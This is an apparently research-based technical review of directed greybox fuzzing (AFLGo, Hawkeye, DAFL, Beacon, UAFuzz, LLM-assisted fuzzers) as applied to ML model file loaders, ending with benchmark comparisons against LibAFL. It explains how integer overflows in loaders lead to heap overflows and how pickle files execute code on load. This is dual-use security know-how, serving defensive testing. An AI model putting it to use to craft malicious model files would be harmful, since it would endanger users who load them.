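# Directed Greybox Fuzzing of Machine Learning Frameworks and Model File Loaders

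## Memory-safety bugs, model files and greybox fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software with a tool, called a fuzzer, that generates many inputs, runs the software on each one and records those that make it fail. Security engineers use it mainly to look for memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Greybox fuzzing adds lightweight feedback, in which the fuzzer measures which parts of the program each input reaches and keeps the inputs that reach new parts. In directed greybox fuzzing, the tester also names particular lines or functions, and the fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to them.

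Machine learning software contains a lot of code worth fuzzing. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have a Python interface, but most of their numerical routines, and much of the code that reads model files, are written in C and C++, which largely leave it to the programmer to check memory accesses. Model files often come from strangers, since anyone can upload one to Hugging Face, the largest public hub. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) reports more than 2.1 million models there.

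### How a memory-safety bug arises

A model file can store a table of numbers preceded by two fields that give the number of rows and columns. The model loader, the code that reads the file and builds the model in memory, multiplies the two fields to work out how many bytes it needs, reserves them and copies the table in. It holds the product in an integer of fixed width *w*, usually 32 or 64 bits. If the true product needs more than *w* bits, the highest bits are dropped and the loader gets a smaller number, the product modulo 2^*w*.

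For example, suppose a machine uses 8-bit integers, whose largest value is 255. Sixteen rows of seventeen one-byte entries need 272 bytes, but 272 modulo 256 is 16, so the loader reserves only 16 bytes. The copying loop counts rows and columns separately, without using the product, so it writes all 272 bytes. The last 256 overwrite whatever is next in memory.

Every step before that write succeeds. Unsigned integers wrap around by definition in C and C++, so the multiplication raises no error, and a request for 16 bytes is ordinary. The effect of the write depends on the neighbouring memory. The program may crash at once, crash much later in unrelated code, or carry on with wrong numbers. In the worst case, an attacker who chose the surplus bytes takes over the program. The loader can prevent this by checking that the product fits before using it, but it needs a similar check for every count,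 length and offset it takes from the file, and a single missing check can leave it vulnerable.

This error is a heap buffer overflow. The heap is the region from which a program requests memory as it runs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual of a widely used error detector, also covers related errors, including out-of-bounds access to global variables or to the stack (the working memory of the functions now running), use after free (using a block of memory after releasing it), and double free (releasing the same block twice).

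### Code execution by design

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, poses a different danger. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python runs when it loads the file. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) single out the instructions that import a Python function or class, call it, or alter an existing object. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild the model, but a hostile file can use them to call something harmful without exploiting a bug. Removing the danger therefore requires a more restrictive loader or a different format rather than an ordinary patch.

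Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%).

Hugging Face released safetensors, a format designed mainly for security, in September 2022, and GGUF, designed mainly for fast loading, followed in August 2023, according to *PickleBall* (2025). A safetensors file contains numbers and a short description of them. According to Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, it cannot store callbacks or even the model's architecture, which keeps injected code out but also limits what developers can save. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

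Removing instructions from the file eliminates code execution by design, but memory corruption can still happen. The loader still reads counts and lengths that a stranger chose, computes sizes from them and writes into blocks of those sizes, as in the toy example, where the table contained only data. GGUF likewise stores weights and descriptive fields, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a since-fixed integer overflow in a GGUF parser that led to reads and writes outside a heap block.

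Writing the loader in a memory-safe language reduces memory corruption. The safetensors library is written in Rust, whose compile-time and run-time checks rule out most out-of-bounds accesses. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited the library in 2023 and found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, though it did find some missing validation, which the developers fixed. A C++ program that parsed the same files would still benefit from the format but would lack Rust's checks.

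### The main formats and their loaders

Six formats matter most here, and C or C++ code parses most of them.

| Format | What the file holds | Usual loader | Parsing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickle | Instructions that rebuild Python objects | Python itself, often through PyTorch or scikit-learn | Python and C |
| safetensors | A JSON header and raw weights | Hugging Face libraries, with PyTorch and other frameworks | Rust |
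| ONNX | A computation graph and weights | Runtimes from several vendors | Mostly C++ |
| TFLite | A computation graph and weights | LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite | C++ |
| GGUF | Descriptive fields and weights | llama.cpp and other programs built on ggml | C and C++ |
| PTE | A compiled model program and its data | PyTorch ExecuTorch | C++ |

ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. It stores a model's graph in Protocol Buffers, a general-purpose binary encoding, and its specification lets vendors write their own runtimes. GGUF is the file format of ggml, the library that llama.cpp uses to run language models on ordinary computers.

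TFLite and PTE are model formats for phones and embedded devices. Both use FlatBuffers, an encoding that lets a program read fields in place without unpacking the file, according to Google's documentation for TFLite and PyTorch's *pte file format* for PTE. Google's *Build once, run everywhere* reports that more than 250,000 applications use TFLite. Meta uses ExecuTorch in Instagram, WhatsApp, its Quest 3 headset and its Ray-Ban glasses, according to PyTorch's introduction to the project, *ExecuTorch*.

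ONNX, TFLite and PTE files also specify which operators to run. An operator is a numerical routine such as convolution, usually written in C++ or GPU code. An attacker can therefore target the loader with a file that contains bad sizes, or write a file that loads cleanly and then triggers a case the operator's programmer did not foresee.

### Who answers for an untrusted model

Framework developers mostly leave users responsible for making sure a model file is safe to load. Digregorio and colleagues examined five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs, and found that many protections move the security burden elsewhere. For example, PyTorch's restricted loading mode accepts little beyond numerical weights, so the user has to obtain the model's code separately and trust that instead. Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, asks the user to review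 and approve a list of unfamiliar types. Hugging Face was the only hub that documented any scanning of uploads.

The researchers then examined two mechanisms advertised as secure ways to restore a complete model, Skops and the "safe mode" of Keras. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which allowed arbitrary code execution. In four, the loader turned names from a JSON text file back into Python functions without enough checking. In the other two, files in an older format bypassed the checks entirely. So using a data format does not even rule out code execution if the loader can build executable objects from the data.

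All six are logic errors in Python code, and the researchers found them by reading the source. A fuzzer that looks for memory errors would very likely have missed them all. The study left safetensors and GGUF to future work, so it gives little idea of how often C++ loaders corrupt memory.

In a small sample of 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models, the "safe mode" label greatly increased trust. Their average comfort with opening a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. Google's security team, however, told the researchers that "models are code" and that it would not treat safe mode as a security boundary.

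TensorFlow's maintainers take the same position in their security policy. They equate running an untrusted model with running untrusted code and recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch. They treat memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. PyTorch's *Security Policy* ranks the ways of loading weights. Its maintainers consider safetensors the safest and the restricted pickle mode secure as far as they know, though with a much larger attack surface. They warn users never to load an untrusted file with unrestricted pickle.

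llama.cpp's *Security Policy* also puts the duty to sandbox on the user, yet the maintainers accept vulnerability reports for the directories that hold the core library and the GGUF parser. The line between a careless user and a faulty parser is not sharp there. These rules matter for reading any count of fuzzing results, because an overflow that only a crafted model can trigger may become a published vulnerability in llama.cpp and remain an ordinary bug in TensorFlow.

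### The greybox fuzzing loop

A blackbox fuzzer observes only a program's outward behaviour. Whitebox tools analyse the code in depth to work out which inputs would take which branch, which is slow on large programs. *SysFuSS* (2026) describes greybox fuzzing as lying between the two, since it collects only a little information on each run.

The tester first writes a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. For a model loader, the harness presents the bytes as a file, calls the loading function and frees whatever it returns. The fuzzer can find bugs only in code that the harness runs, so a harness that stops after loading will not expose a bug in an operator. *Orion* (2025) warns that a poor harness may also misuse the interface and cause spurious crashes that hide the real ones. Many harnesses run under libFuzzer (documented in LLVM's *libFuzzer*),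 which calls the same function repeatedly inside one process to avoid the overhead of restarting the program for each input.

The tester also supplies seeds, the inputs from which the fuzzer starts. For a loader these might be a few small, valid model files. Then the loop begins:

1. The fuzzer picks a seed and assigns it "energy", which sets how many mutated copies to make. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the fuzzer that made the method popular, bases this on the seed's running time, the code it covers and when the fuzzer generated it, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026).
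2. It mutates the seed. It may flip bits, delete or swap blocks of bytes, insert words from a dictionary, or splice in a piece of another seed; *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) has a long catalogue of such operations.
3. The harness runs the new input, while small probes that the compiler inserted record which edges it crosses. An edge is a jump from one block of code to the next.
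4. If the input crossed an edge that no earlier input had crossed, it joins the seeds. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) credits AFL's success to this simple combination of edge feedback and byte-level mutation. The combination is especially useful for structured files, many of which open with a fixed four-byte marker that random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries (2^32). A valid seed passes this check from the start, and its mutated copies fail at various later ones. A copy that reaches new code becomes a seed itself, so the seeds gradually exercise more of the parser without anyone describing the format to the fuzzer. Checksums and comparisons with long constants remain an obstacle, as *Orion* also notes. An input that almost matches usually reaches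 no new code, so the fuzzer discards it.

The loop needs a reliable way to detect errors, but an overflow of a few bytes often causes no visible failure. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop it when a memory or arithmetic error occurs. AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around each block of memory and checks each access as it happens. In the toy example, it would stop the program at the seventeenth byte and print the chain of function calls that led there. According to LLVM, AddressSanitizer typically slows a program by a factor of two.

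Coverage feedback can miss progress toward bugs of this kind. Any valid model file takes the toy loader through the multiplication, the allocation and the copy. A file whose product wraps around takes the same path, so it adds no new edge, and the fuzzer has to find sizes that cause the overflow by chance. How soon that happens depends a good deal on how many of its tries reach those lines.

### Whether to aim

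An undirected fuzzer seeks new coverage anywhere in the program, but the code that parses a model file is a small part of a large codebase. Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6 has about 900,000 lines of C++, and a recent Debian package of llama.cpp has about 354,000. The tester may well know which functions compute sizes from file fields, or which ones changed last week. A directed fuzzer can take such a function as its target site and give more energy to seeds whose execution paths come closer to it.

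Directed fuzzing, which aims at chosen functions, may not find memory-safety bugs in this code sooner than fuzzing that seeks coverage everywhere. The usual measure is time to exposure, the time a fuzzer takes to trigger a given bug. If the harness calls the loader directly and the seeds are valid files, ordinary mutation may reach the suspect lines within seconds. The fuzzer must then find the wrong sizes that trigger the bug, and closeness to the target does not guide that search. Directed fuzzing also requires analysing the program beforehand to estimate which code is close to the target, and it leaves less effort for bugs the tester did not suspect.

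## How a directed fuzzer steers towards chosen code

A directed fuzzer needs a measure of how close each seed comes to the target site, and a rule that gives closer seeds more energy, meaning more mutated copies. Böhme, Pham and colleagues supplied both in 2017 with AFLGo, a modified version of AFL described in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*. Many later tools build on AFLGo. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) surveyed 42 directed fuzzers and found that 13 use its distance scheme.

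Before AFLGo, most directed tools relied on symbolic execution, which turns the conditions along a path into a logical formula and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies it. This is precise, but a greybox fuzzer can run several orders of magnitude more inputs in the time the solver takes to find one. AFLGo keeps most of a greybox fuzzer's speed because it analyses the program once, at compile time.

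### From function distance to seed distance

AFLGo uses a call graph, which shows which functions call which, and a control-flow graph for each function. The nodes of a control-flow graph are basic blocks (runs of instructions with no branch inside), and its edges are the possible jumps between them.

The distance d_f(n, t) from a function n to a target function t is the number of calls on the shortest path between them. If there are several targets, AFLGo combines the distances to all those that n can reach:

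`d_f(n, T_f) = [ Σ d_f(n, t)⁻¹ ]⁻¹`

Suppose a model loader has two target functions. One helper function is 1 call from the first target and 3 calls from the second, so AFLGo's formula gives it a combined distance of (1/1 + 1/3)⁻¹ = 0.75. Another helper is 2 calls from each target, so its combined distance is (1/2 + 1/2)⁻¹ = 1. The plain average is 2 for both helpers, but AFLGo's formula ranks the first as closer because it is only 1 call from a target.

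Böhme and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but the printed formula doesn't multiply by the number of targets. A true harmonic mean would give the two helpers 1.5 and 2, which ranks them in the same order. The difference matters only when functions can reach different numbers of targets.

AFLGo then gives each basic block m a distance d_b(m, T_b):

- 0, if the block contains a target site;
- 10 times the smallest function distance among the functions it calls, if any of those can reach a target;
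- otherwise `[ Σ (d_b(m, k) + d_b(k, T_b))⁻¹ ]⁻¹`, where k runs over the blocks of the same function that make such calls, and d_b(m, k) counts the jumps from m to k.

The factor of 10 makes a call count for more than a jump. If a block in the toy loader calls the helper, whose distance is 0.75, the block's distance is 7.5. A block that checks the file header one jump earlier gets 8.5, and the function's entry block, one jump before that, gets 9.5.

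The distance of a seed s is the plain average over the blocks in its execution trace ξ(s):

`d(s, T_b) = Σ d_b(m, T_b) / |ξ(s)|`

Counting only the blocks of this one function, a seed that passes the header check scores (9.5 + 8.5 + 7.5) / 3 = 8.5. A seed that fails the check goes to an error exit, which cannot reach a target and drops out of the average, so it scores (9.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 9. Finally, AFLGo rescales the distances so that the closest seed so far gets 0 and the farthest gets 1:

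`d̃ = (d − minD) / (maxD − minD)`

If these two seeds are the extremes, a gap of half a unit becomes the whole range.

All the graph work happens before fuzzing starts. During a run, the inserted probes only add up the stored block distances and count the blocks, which takes 16 extra bytes of shared memory.

### From exploration to exploitation

Always mutating the closest seed would be a mistake, since it may sit in front of a branch that no input can take. AFLGo therefore borrows simulated annealing, a search method that tolerates poor candidates early on and becomes choosier as a "temperature" falls. The tester picks a time t_x at which the search should have become mostly greedy, and the temperature at time t is

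`T = 20^(−t/t_x)`

It starts at 1 and reaches 0.05 at t_x. Each seed then gets a score p, which AFLGo uses to scale the energy that AFL would have assigned:

`p = (1 − d̃)(1 − T) + 0.5·T`

`energy = AFL energy × 2^(10(p − 0.5))`

At the start every seed has p = 0.5, so the multiplier is 1 and AFLGo behaves like AFL. Substituting one formula into the other gives a multiplier of 2^(10(1 − T)(0.5 − d̃)), which has these values:

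| Time | Temperature | Nearest seed (d̃ = 0) | Middle seed (d̃ = 0.5) | Farthest seed (d̃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t_x / 4 | 0.47 | 6.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| t_x / 2 | 0.22 | 14.7 | 1 | 0.068 |
| t_x | 0.05 | 26.9 | 1 | 0.037 |
| Limit | 0 | 32 | 1 | 0.031 |

At t_x, AFLGo makes about 2,690 copies of the toy seed that passed the header check and about 4 of the one that failed, if AFL would have made 100 of each. The ratio is about 724 to 1, and it approaches 1,024 to 1 as the run continues.

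The choice of t_x determines how much the fuzzer steers before it finds a bug. Böhme and colleagues' best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read private memory. AFLGo found it in an average of 19 minutes over 30 runs, while KATCH, a symbolic-execution tool, did not find it in 24 hours. But t_x was 20 hours, so by the formula the nearest seed was getting only about 1.4 times as much energy as the farthest when the bug appeared. The result is therefore good evidence that greybox fuzzing is faster than symbolic execution, but much weaker evidence that steering helps.

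### Patch testing and crash reproduction

AFLGo is designed for testers who already know which code matters. In patch testing, the target sites are the lines that a recent commit changed. OpenSSL had almost half a million lines of code, and the commit that introduced Heartbleed added just over 500, so a fuzzer that spreads its effort over the whole library spends most of it on code that the commit did not change.

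Patch testing can also expose incomplete fixes, which stop the reported input but let other inputs trigger the same bug. The researchers aimed AFLGo at the 50 most recent commits of libxml2, an XML parser, and it found four buffer overflows. Two came from incomplete fixes. In one case the developers had corrected the code for one kind of name but not for a more general kind, and in the other they had repaired the HTML parser but not the XML parser. The other two overflows were in functions on the way to a recently patched one. AFLGo also crashed a patched version of libming, a library for Flash files, with the same chain of calls as the original bug. In *BEACON*, a 2022 paper on another directed fuzzer, Huang, Guo and colleagues report 14 incomplete fixes and 8 new bugs from the same kind of test. At least one published vulnerability in a model loader also came from an incomplete fix, so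 this kind of test is easy to apply to model loaders too.

In crash reproduction, the tester has a report of a crash but not the file that caused it. A video player, for example, may send its developers a stack trace (the list of functions active at the time of the crash) but not the user's private video. The developers set the functions in the trace as targets, and the fuzzer searches for another input that crashes there. According to a figure cited in *SoK* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), developers cannot reproduce 45.1% of ordinary bug reports because of missing information and privacy limits. A company's unreleased model could be just as confidential, so the same method might help reproduce crashes in model file loaders, though these papers did not test that use.

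Directed fuzzers can also check warnings from static analysers, tools that flag suspicious lines without running the program. The fuzzer targets the flagged line, and a crash there confirms the bug. If there is no crash, the warning may still be correct, because fuzzing cannot show that a line is safe.

### Missing calls and misleading paths

AFLGo's distance metric depends on the quality of its graphs. It relies on the assumptions that the call graph contains the relevant calls, that shorter paths are easier to follow, and that an input is equally likely to take either side of a branch. Later work has challenged all three assumptions.

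The call graph omits indirect calls, such as calls through a function pointer, whose destination the program decides at run time. In the commits that Böhme and colleagues used to compare AFLGo with KATCH, more than half of the changed blocks were accessible only through indirect calls or jumps. *Hawkeye* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which the program calls the target function only through pointers. No other function then appears able to reach the target, so AFLGo gets no guidance towards it.

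Hawkeye finds the possible targets of calls through pointers with points-to analysis, which estimates the set of things each pointer can refer to. For every assignment p = q, the analysis adds everything in q's set to p's set, and it repeats this until no set grows. A call through p then gets an edge to every function in p's set. The analysis ignores the order of statements and the context of each call, which makes it fast enough to be practical but makes the sets larger than they should be. Its running time still grows with the cube of the program's size. Hawkeye requires the source code and relies on the sets staying small enough to tell one route from another.

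Favouring short paths can also steer a fuzzer away from a bug. Chen and colleagues examined a bug in GNU Binutils, a collection of tools for program files, where the crash happened only if the program took a long route to the target function. They measured distance in calls for simplicity. The long route averaged 1.6, a harmless short route to the same function averaged 1, and a path that missed the function averaged 1.5. AFLGo favours lower averages, so it would rank the crashing route last. Hawkeye multiplies its distance score by a second measure, which rewards a seed for executing many of the functions that can lead to the target and penalises it for executing others. It also makes fewer drastic mutations once a seed has reached the target, to avoid losing the route.

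Bai and Wu (2025), in *AFLGopher*, criticise distance measures that ignore how likely inputs are to take each branch. A dangerous function may be one jump away, but behind a comparison with a secret token that random mutation will almost never match. In their benchmarks, inputs took one side more often than the other at 96% of branching statements. AFLGopher estimates the chance of each branch from how often earlier inputs took it, and includes that estimate in the distance. For branches that no input has reached, it uses the estimate from similar ones, such as other checks for a failed memory allocation. This assumes that branches with a similar purpose behave alike, which held up well in the 1,000 branches the researchers grouped by hand.

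### Following the data

Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *DAFL* (2023), abandon the control-flow distance. Their tool traces backwards from the target site to find the statements whose values flow into it, and links each definition of a variable to its later uses. If L is the distance from the target to the farthest statement in this graph, a statement c at distance |c − t| scores

`score(c) = L − |c − t| + 1`

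DAFL scores a seed by adding up the scores of the statements it executes, then assigns it energy in proportion to that total divided by the average seed score. It collects coverage only from functions that contain scored statements, so reaching unrelated code does not count as new coverage.

The DAFL paper's main example is libming, whose file parser resembles a model loader. The program reads a type code for each block of the file, looks it up in a table of 80 entries, and calls the function it finds there. The main function can reach 389 functions, an input that triggers the bug runs 31 of them, and DAFL selects 4 as relevant. The paper compares a malformed file that the program rejects at once with a well-formed file that gets further. AFLGo prioritizes files with lower distances, so it wrongly ranks the malformed file (34.5) ahead of the well-formed one (36.75). DAFL prioritizes higher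 scores and correctly ranks the well-formed file first, with a score of 2 against 1.

DAFL assumes that data flow connects the important code to the target, so it can miss a function that decides whether the target runs but passes no value to it. Kim and colleagues attribute four weak results mainly to such omissions. When they added the missing functions by hand, three of the four results improved greatly. Their analyser also handles only C, which excludes most machine learning frameworks.

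### Stopping runs that cannot arrive

Huang and colleagues built Beacon, a tool that stops a run as soon as the run can no longer reach the target line. They repeated four of the AFLGo experiments and found that more than 95% of the inputs never reached the target line.

Beacon's simplest rule is to end a run when it reaches a block with no path to the target. Beacon also works backwards from the target to find which values the program's variables must have for a run to get there. Suppose the target lies behind the check w > 10, and just before the check the program either subtracts 15 from w or replaces w with 15 − w. Then w must have been above 25 or below 5 before that change. Beacon inserts a test right after the program sets w, before either change, and aborts any run where the value is between 5 and 25.

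To keep the analysis fast, Beacon stores only ranges of values and simple relations between variables, such as v = y − x, and merges ranges when there are too many alternatives. In the researchers' experiments, it cut off about 83% of execution paths. SieveFuzz, by Srivastava and co-authors, also confines fuzzing to paths that can reach the target, but it does not use distances.

Pruning is safe only if the analysis finds every real path, because a wrong cut can make a bug impossible to find, whereas a wrong distance only wastes time. *TOPr* (2023) argues that pruning fuzzers miss many critical paths because static analysis cannot fully recover indirect control flow, and programs often contain tens of thousands of indirect edges. Beacon uses a pointer analysis that keeps paths when in doubt, so it is less likely to cut off the bug but also prunes less. Beacon also fails on complicated loops.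 Kim and colleagues found that it could infer no conditions for the two functions that mattered in the libming parser.

### Bugs that need events in order

A use after free occurs when a program allocates a block of memory, frees it and then uses it. Nguyen, Bardin and colleagues point out in *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities* (2020) that AFLGo and Hawkeye cannot distinguish a run that reaches the code for these three steps in this order from one that reaches it in another.

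UAFuzz scores a seed by how much of the required sequence of allocation, free and use it completes. In the UAFuzz paper's toy program, one input triggers the allocation and the free but not the final use. AFL discards this input because other inputs have already covered each of these places separately. UAFuzz keeps it because it has completed more of the sequence than any other seed, and a further mutation then adds the missing use.

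UAFuzz works on compiled programs and needs no source code, but it assumes that the tester already has stack traces for all three events. This usually means that somebody has triggered the bug before, so UAFuzz is better suited to reproducing bugs and testing patches than to finding unknown bugs in a new loader.

### Grammars and language models

A fuzzer can also start from a grammar that describes valid inputs. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (Kirschner and Soremekun, 2025) presents FdLoop, which assigns a probability to each grammar rule and uses these probabilities to generate inputs. It keeps the input that best serves the tester's goal, relearns the probabilities from that input and repeats. In one example, a program that computes greatest common divisors throws an exception when a certain argument is zero. Once a mutation triggers this exception, FdLoop makes zeros more common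 in the next round.

FdLoop's goals are code coverage, exceptions, run time and the variety of links between input features and program methods. Users cannot set a chosen line of code as a goal, so FdLoop is directed in a looser sense than AFLGo. It also assumes that a grammar exists. The researchers tested it on Java programs that read JSON, CSS and JavaScript. Binary model files would be harder to generate, because an ordinary grammar cannot express the rule that a count in the header must match the number of records that follow. A generator for such files would need extra rules for counts, lengths and offsets.

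Language models can supply some of this knowledge from the source code. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (Xu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) presents HGFuzzer, which first uses static analysis to find the shortest chain of calls to the target from the program's main function or, failing that, from a public library function. A language model then reads each function in the chain and lists the conditions that must hold for it to make the next call. For one image library, these conditions concerned the file's opening characters, the largest pixel value and the colour format. The model uses this list to write a harness, seeds that should reach the target, and mutation routines suited to the suspected bug. *SeedSmith* (2026) also uses a language model to write seeds.

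HGFuzzer relies on static analysis to find a complete call chain and on the model to read the conditions correctly. A model can also write a poor harness that causes spurious crashes, so a person still has to confirm that a real file can reach the bug.

*Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model to predict the call stack at the moment of the crash, then ranks seeds by how much of that stack they cover. Its example is an old bug in cxxfilt, a tool that decodes C++ names. The better of two seeds needs only a change to its text to trigger the bug, while the other also needs a different program option. AFLGo ranks the worse seed higher because its distance is shorter, at 5.64 against 5.75. DAFL also ranks the worse seed higher, with a score of 10 against 6. Ranking by the predicted stack favors the better seed, which covers two of the three entries while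 the other covers one.

The researchers also considered predicting every block on the path, but language models did this poorly, with an accuracy score (F1) of about 0.20, against more than 0.70 for call stacks. Even correct full paths guided the fuzzer almost no better than call stacks. However, a wrongly predicted stack would send the fuzzer the wrong way with no warning. *Attention Distance* (2025) keeps AFLGo and replaces only its distance, using the weight that a language model gives to each statement.

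### Applying this to framework code

These papers mostly evaluate their tools on ordinary libraries and command-line programs, so what follows for machine learning frameworks is inference from the mechanisms.

Operators are the hardest targets to steer towards. A framework typically keeps them in a registry, a table that links each operator's name to a function, and calls the function through a pointer when a model uses that operator. AFLGo's call graph would lack an edge for this call, so no block in the loader would have a distance to a target inside an operator. Points-to analysis would restore the edge but might also add one to every other operator in the registry. The calling block would then have the same distance whichever operator the file names, and the fuzzer would not favour files that name the right one. A tester can avoid the problem by starting from a model that already uses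 the operator, or by writing a harness that calls it directly, but either step leaves less for steering to do. The problem should be much smaller in code that parses a file through ordinary direct calls.

Larger codebases also take longer to analyse. Debian's PyTorch package has about two and a half times as much C++ code as its llama.cpp package. If the analysis time grows with the cube of the number of lines, Hawkeye's kind of analysis could take about 16 times as long on PyTorch, and in patch testing the tester has to repeat it for each new version. Building and analysing only the library that holds the loader would reduce this time, if the build system allows it.

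Loops may also make the distance less informative. AFLGo's probes add a block's distance every time the block runs, including on each pass through a loop. Suppose a loader runs a block at distance 20 a thousand times while it reads descriptive fields, and then runs ten blocks at distance 5. The average falls only from 20 to 19.85, so a seed that reaches the interesting code can have almost the same average distance as one that stops just before it. Small seed files would reduce the effect.

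A loader also has many plausible targets, and naming them all weakens the guidance. Under AFLGo's printed formula, a function ten calls away from each of ten targets has a distance of 1, the same as a function one call away from a single target. If targets were everywhere, the fuzzer would mostly move towards code from which much of the loader is reachable, which is close to what an undirected fuzzer does. *Multiple Targets Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) addresses part of this by giving each sequence of targets its own priority and tracking how much of it the seeds have covered. AFLChurn, one of the fuzzers in the 2020 survey, weights blocks by how recently or how often developers changed them. For a loader under active development, a short list of recent changes is probably more useful than a list of every size calculation.

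The most serious limit is that neither AFLGo nor DAFL steers towards the particular values that some overflows need, such as the one in the toy loader. AFLGo gives the multiplication a distance of 0 whether or not the sizes wrap around. DAFL traces the sizes back to the file, but it rewards a seed for executing the statements along the way, whatever values they produce. Kim and colleagues dropped two bugs from their benchmark because no fuzzer had triggered them within 24 hours, and they explain that both need very specific inputs. One is a division by zero in an image library that happens only when two fields in the file have exact values.

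A tester can turn part of the value problem into a reachability problem by having the compiler add an explicit overflow check and targeting the branch taken when the check fails. ParmeSan, another directed fuzzer, takes its targets from sanitizer checks in this way. The fuzzer still has to find sizes that make the check fail. Beacon's ranges would rarely help with that, because knowing that a product is too large does little to narrow the range of either factor alone.

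Taint tracking looks more promising for this last step. It records which input bytes affect a given value, so the fuzzer can focus its mutations on those bytes. Böhme and colleagues treat it as a separate technique, partly because it needs a seed that already reaches the suspect line. That requirement limits its use on most software but may not matter for a model loader, since loading any valid model file is likely to run the main size calculations.

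## Benchmark trials of directed against undirected fuzzers

Directed fuzzing is worth the extra effort only if it finds bugs sooner than a good undirected fuzzer. Most published trials are weak evidence of this because they compare directed fuzzers with each other or with AFL, which has had no significant update for several years. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, EuroS&P 2025) instead used LibAFL, a modern undirected fuzzer, as the baseline. None of the directed fuzzers it tested beat LibAFL overall.

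### Moving the steering rules to a modern fuzzer

All 12 directed fuzzers that Geretto and colleagues reviewed start a new process for each input. Undirected fuzzers have moved to in-process fuzzing, which is much faster, and have also gained CMPLOG and MOPT. CMPLOG records the values that the program compares. If the program checks four bytes of the input against a constant, CMPLOG copies the constant into those bytes, which gets the input past many of the fixed markers that block ordinary mutation. MOPT gives more time to the kinds of mutation that have recently produced useful inputs.

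An old base fuzzer can make a steering method look better than it is, producing gains that Geretto and colleagues call "imaginary". The method may get past a check that CMPLOG in a newer base would have solved anyway, and its overhead is a smaller share of each run when every run is slow.

They therefore rebuilt the steering rules of AFLGo, Hawkeye and DAFL on top of LibAFL, so that each version differs from the baseline almost only in its steering and the analysis behind it. They also ran the original Beacon, which needs a new process for each input because stopping a run halfway leaves the process in a state that a harness cannot clean up. Beacon ran without AddressSanitizer, which gave it a speed advantage.

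In the rebuilt versions, the researchers replaced Hawkeye's mutation rule with MOPT and approximated DAFL's data-flow analysis with a different tool, so some of the poor results below may come from the rebuilding.

### Bugs, runs and timeouts

The bugs come from MAGMA, a benchmark whose developers put real past bugs back into nine open-source projects. A small check beside each bug records when an input triggers it, so nobody has to work out which bug caused a crash. The projects handle PNG and TIFF images, audio, XML, PDF, SQL, encryption, PHP and Lua. Geretto and colleagues left out Lua because it has no harness for in-process fuzzing. None of the projects is a machine learning framework, though several read binary files, as a model loader does.

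The main trials covered 40 pairs of a harness and a bug, including 38 different bugs. Each fuzzer ran 16 times on each pair, with 24 hours and one processor core per run. The reported times include the build.

Time to exposure is hard to average because some runs end before the fuzzer finds the bug. Suppose three runs find a bug after 1, 2 and 3 hours, and two more find nothing in 24 hours. The mean is 2 hours if the tester drops the failed runs and 10.8 hours if the tester counts them as 24 hours. Neither figure is right, since nobody knows how long the failed runs would have taken. The median of all five runs is 3 hours regardless of how long that is.

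Geretto and colleagues use medians from survival analysis, which accounts for trials that end before the fuzzer triggers the bug. They compare two fuzzers by estimating a hazard ratio, which measures how much more likely one is than the other to trigger the bug in the next moment if neither has done so yet.

### More losses than wins

The rebuilt AFLGo was significantly faster than LibAFL on 1 pair and significantly slower on 6. The table gives both counts for each of the four directed fuzzers, using the paper's hazard ratios and a 5% significance level.

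| Directed fuzzer | Faster, with build time | Slower, with build time | Faster, without build time | Slower, without build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AFLGo | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Rebuilt Hawkeye | 2 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Rebuilt DAFL | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Beacon | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

These counts omit pairs for which the statistical model gives no ratio, which can happen when the two fuzzers' times do not overlap. One SQLite bug took LibAFL 3 minutes and the rebuilt Hawkeye 2.2 hours, almost all of it build time. This bug is missing from the "with build time" columns but appears as a loss in the others, so ignoring build time can raise the number of losses.

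AFLGo won only once, and by a small margin. It found a bug in libsndfile, an audio library, in 3.5 minutes, while LibAFL took 5.0. The model gave a result for 31 pairs, so one or two would be expected to pass a 5% test by chance even if the fuzzers were equally good.

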